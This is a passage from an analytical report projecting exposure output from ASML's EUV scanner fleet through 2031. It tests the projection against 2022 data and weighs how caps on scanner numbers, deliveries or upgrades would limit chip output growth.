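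Without the boost from the last deliveries, exposures in the central path would be only 16% higher in 2031 than in 2026, or 3% a year. They would be 48% higher in the high path, or about 8% a year, and 8% lower in the low path. Running time accounts for much of the difference between the paths. It is also the hardest term to estimate, because ASML's latest published count of exposures for the whole fleet dates from early 2023.

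The low and high paths each combine assumptions that all point the same way, so each path is less likely than any one of its assumptions. Output could still go outside this range. A large upgrade for the NXE:3600D could push it above the high path. If ASML stopped servicing existing scanners as well as supplying new ones, output would fall below the low path as parts wore out.

### Testing the model on 2022

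Fitting the same kind of curve to the years 2019 to 2021 gives a projection that can be compared with later results. The fleet achieved 15.8% of its rating in 2019, 23.4% in 2020 and 28.7% in 2021, so the second increase was about 70% as large as the first. If each later increase were again 70% of the one before, the fleet would reach 32.4% of its rating in 2022 and level off at about 41%.

| Method, using data for 2019 to 2021 | Exposures in 2022 | Error |
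|---|---|---|
| Fraction achieved rises towards a ceiling | 58 million | 12% too high |
| Output per scanner keeps growing at its average rate | 68 million | 32% too high |
| Fraction achieved stays at its 2021 level | 52 million | 1% too low |
| Actual | 52 million | |

All three methods use the actual number of scanners in 2022, and the first and third also use their actual average rating. The curve does much better than extending the average growth rate, but assuming no improvement would have done best.

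The curve's error in 2022 may partly reflect new scanners taking longer to start work. Among scanners at work, the curve predicts a 9% rise in the fraction achieved that year. The fraction actually rose about 10% if new scanners took three quarters to start work in 2022, but fell 2% if they still took two. Weak demand late in the year could also explain part of the error.

This is a weak test in any case. A curve of this shape always fits three points exactly if the increases are shrinking, so only the 2022 point tests it. The early counts are also heavily rounded. If the true running totals were 3.5 million at the end of 2018 and 10.5 million a year later, improvement was speeding up until 2021, and the data would imply no ceiling.

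The test helps in choosing assumptions. Rising from the starting point of 29% to the fitted ceiling of 41% would allow another 41% of growth, but the central path allows only 10% growth because the curve overshot in its first year.

### Why the average for 2019 to 2022 misleads

Output per scanner grew by 30% a year from 2019 to 2022, or by 22% excluding the effect of faster new models. Even the lower rate could not continue until 2033, because a fleet that achieved 29% of its rating in 2026 would exceed 100% by then. It would have to expose wafers faster than its rated speed, around the clock, with no stops for maintenance.

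The average also includes the one-time catch-up of 2020 and 2021. Excluding the ramp-up of new machines, output from the installed machines in the central path grows by 3% a year over the first five years, about a seventh of the 22%.

### Growth with deliveries

In April 2026, ASML expected to produce at least 60 Low-NA scanners that year and at least 80 in 2027. By July, it had raised those numbers to around 65 and 85, and it was studying a further 30% increase for 2028, to about 110.

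In October, Fouquet said even this would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that ASML was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028 on. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, but Dassen had said in July that it would matter only after 2028. Until then, the company plans to increase output from its existing clean rooms, partly by moving prototypes and research machines out of them.

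Converting the plans into rated capacity requires an assumption about the mix of models. Dassen said ASML would introduce the NXE:3800F in small quantities in 2027, so the estimate below assumes five that year and 55 in 2028, with NXE:3800Es making up the rest. It allows one quarter for setup and excludes upgrades and changes in use.

| Rated capacity at work, compared with 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
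| Deliveries as planned | +30% | +71% |
| No deliveries after 2026 | +19% | +20% |

The difference is modest in 2027 because many of the scanners delivered that year would start work late in the year or after it. By 2028, stopping deliveries would leave rated capacity 30% lower than planned. Upgrades and better use of the installed scanners would make up only part of this gap. In the central path, they raise the no-delivery figure for 2028 from 20% to 32%, but they would also raise output if the fleet kept growing.

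### What this means for a limit on scanner numbers

Freezing the number of scanners at the end of 2026 would sharply slow growth in exposures, but total output would keep rising at first. In the central path, exposures rise by 26% in the first year, mostly because scanners that have already shipped reach full production. To prevent this, a government would have to stop chipmakers from installing or starting up machines they had already received.

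A ban on upgrades would lower output growth by 2031 from 39% to 27% in the central path and from 88% to 63% in the high path. Most of the growth would remain because neither ramp-up nor better scheduling depends on upgrades.

Such a ban would also be harder to enforce than a ban on deliveries, because ASML provides many upgrades as software. Repairs can also raise throughput. The NXE:3600D reached 185 wafers per hour with a more reflective collector, so replacing a worn collector with the newer type might count as service and still make the scanner faster. The existing restriction on servicing DUV machines in China addresses this by capping the increase in throughput at 1%, whatever its cause.

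The date the limit took effect would matter more than whether it covered upgrades. ASML's planned deliveries for 2027 would add 31% to the fleet's combined rating, almost twice the 16% that ten years of upgrades and better use add in the central path, after retirements. A long negotiation over the limit would also give chipmakers time to order scanners before it began.

If a treaty capped the number of scanners but let owners exchange old ones for new ones, they could replace all 102 NXE:3400Bs and NXE:3400Cs with NXE:3800Fs. This would raise the scanners' combined rating by 22% while keeping their number at 377.

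The processes chipmakers chose would determine how much of the extra output became extra chips. Harchandani's figures imply 38% more exposures per advanced logic wafer in 2030 than in 2025. If exposures per wafer rose by a similar percentage over the five years from 2026, the increase would absorb nearly all of the 39% growth in the central path, and the number of finished logic wafers would stay about the same. Chipmakers that kept their existing processes could use the whole 39% to make more wafers.
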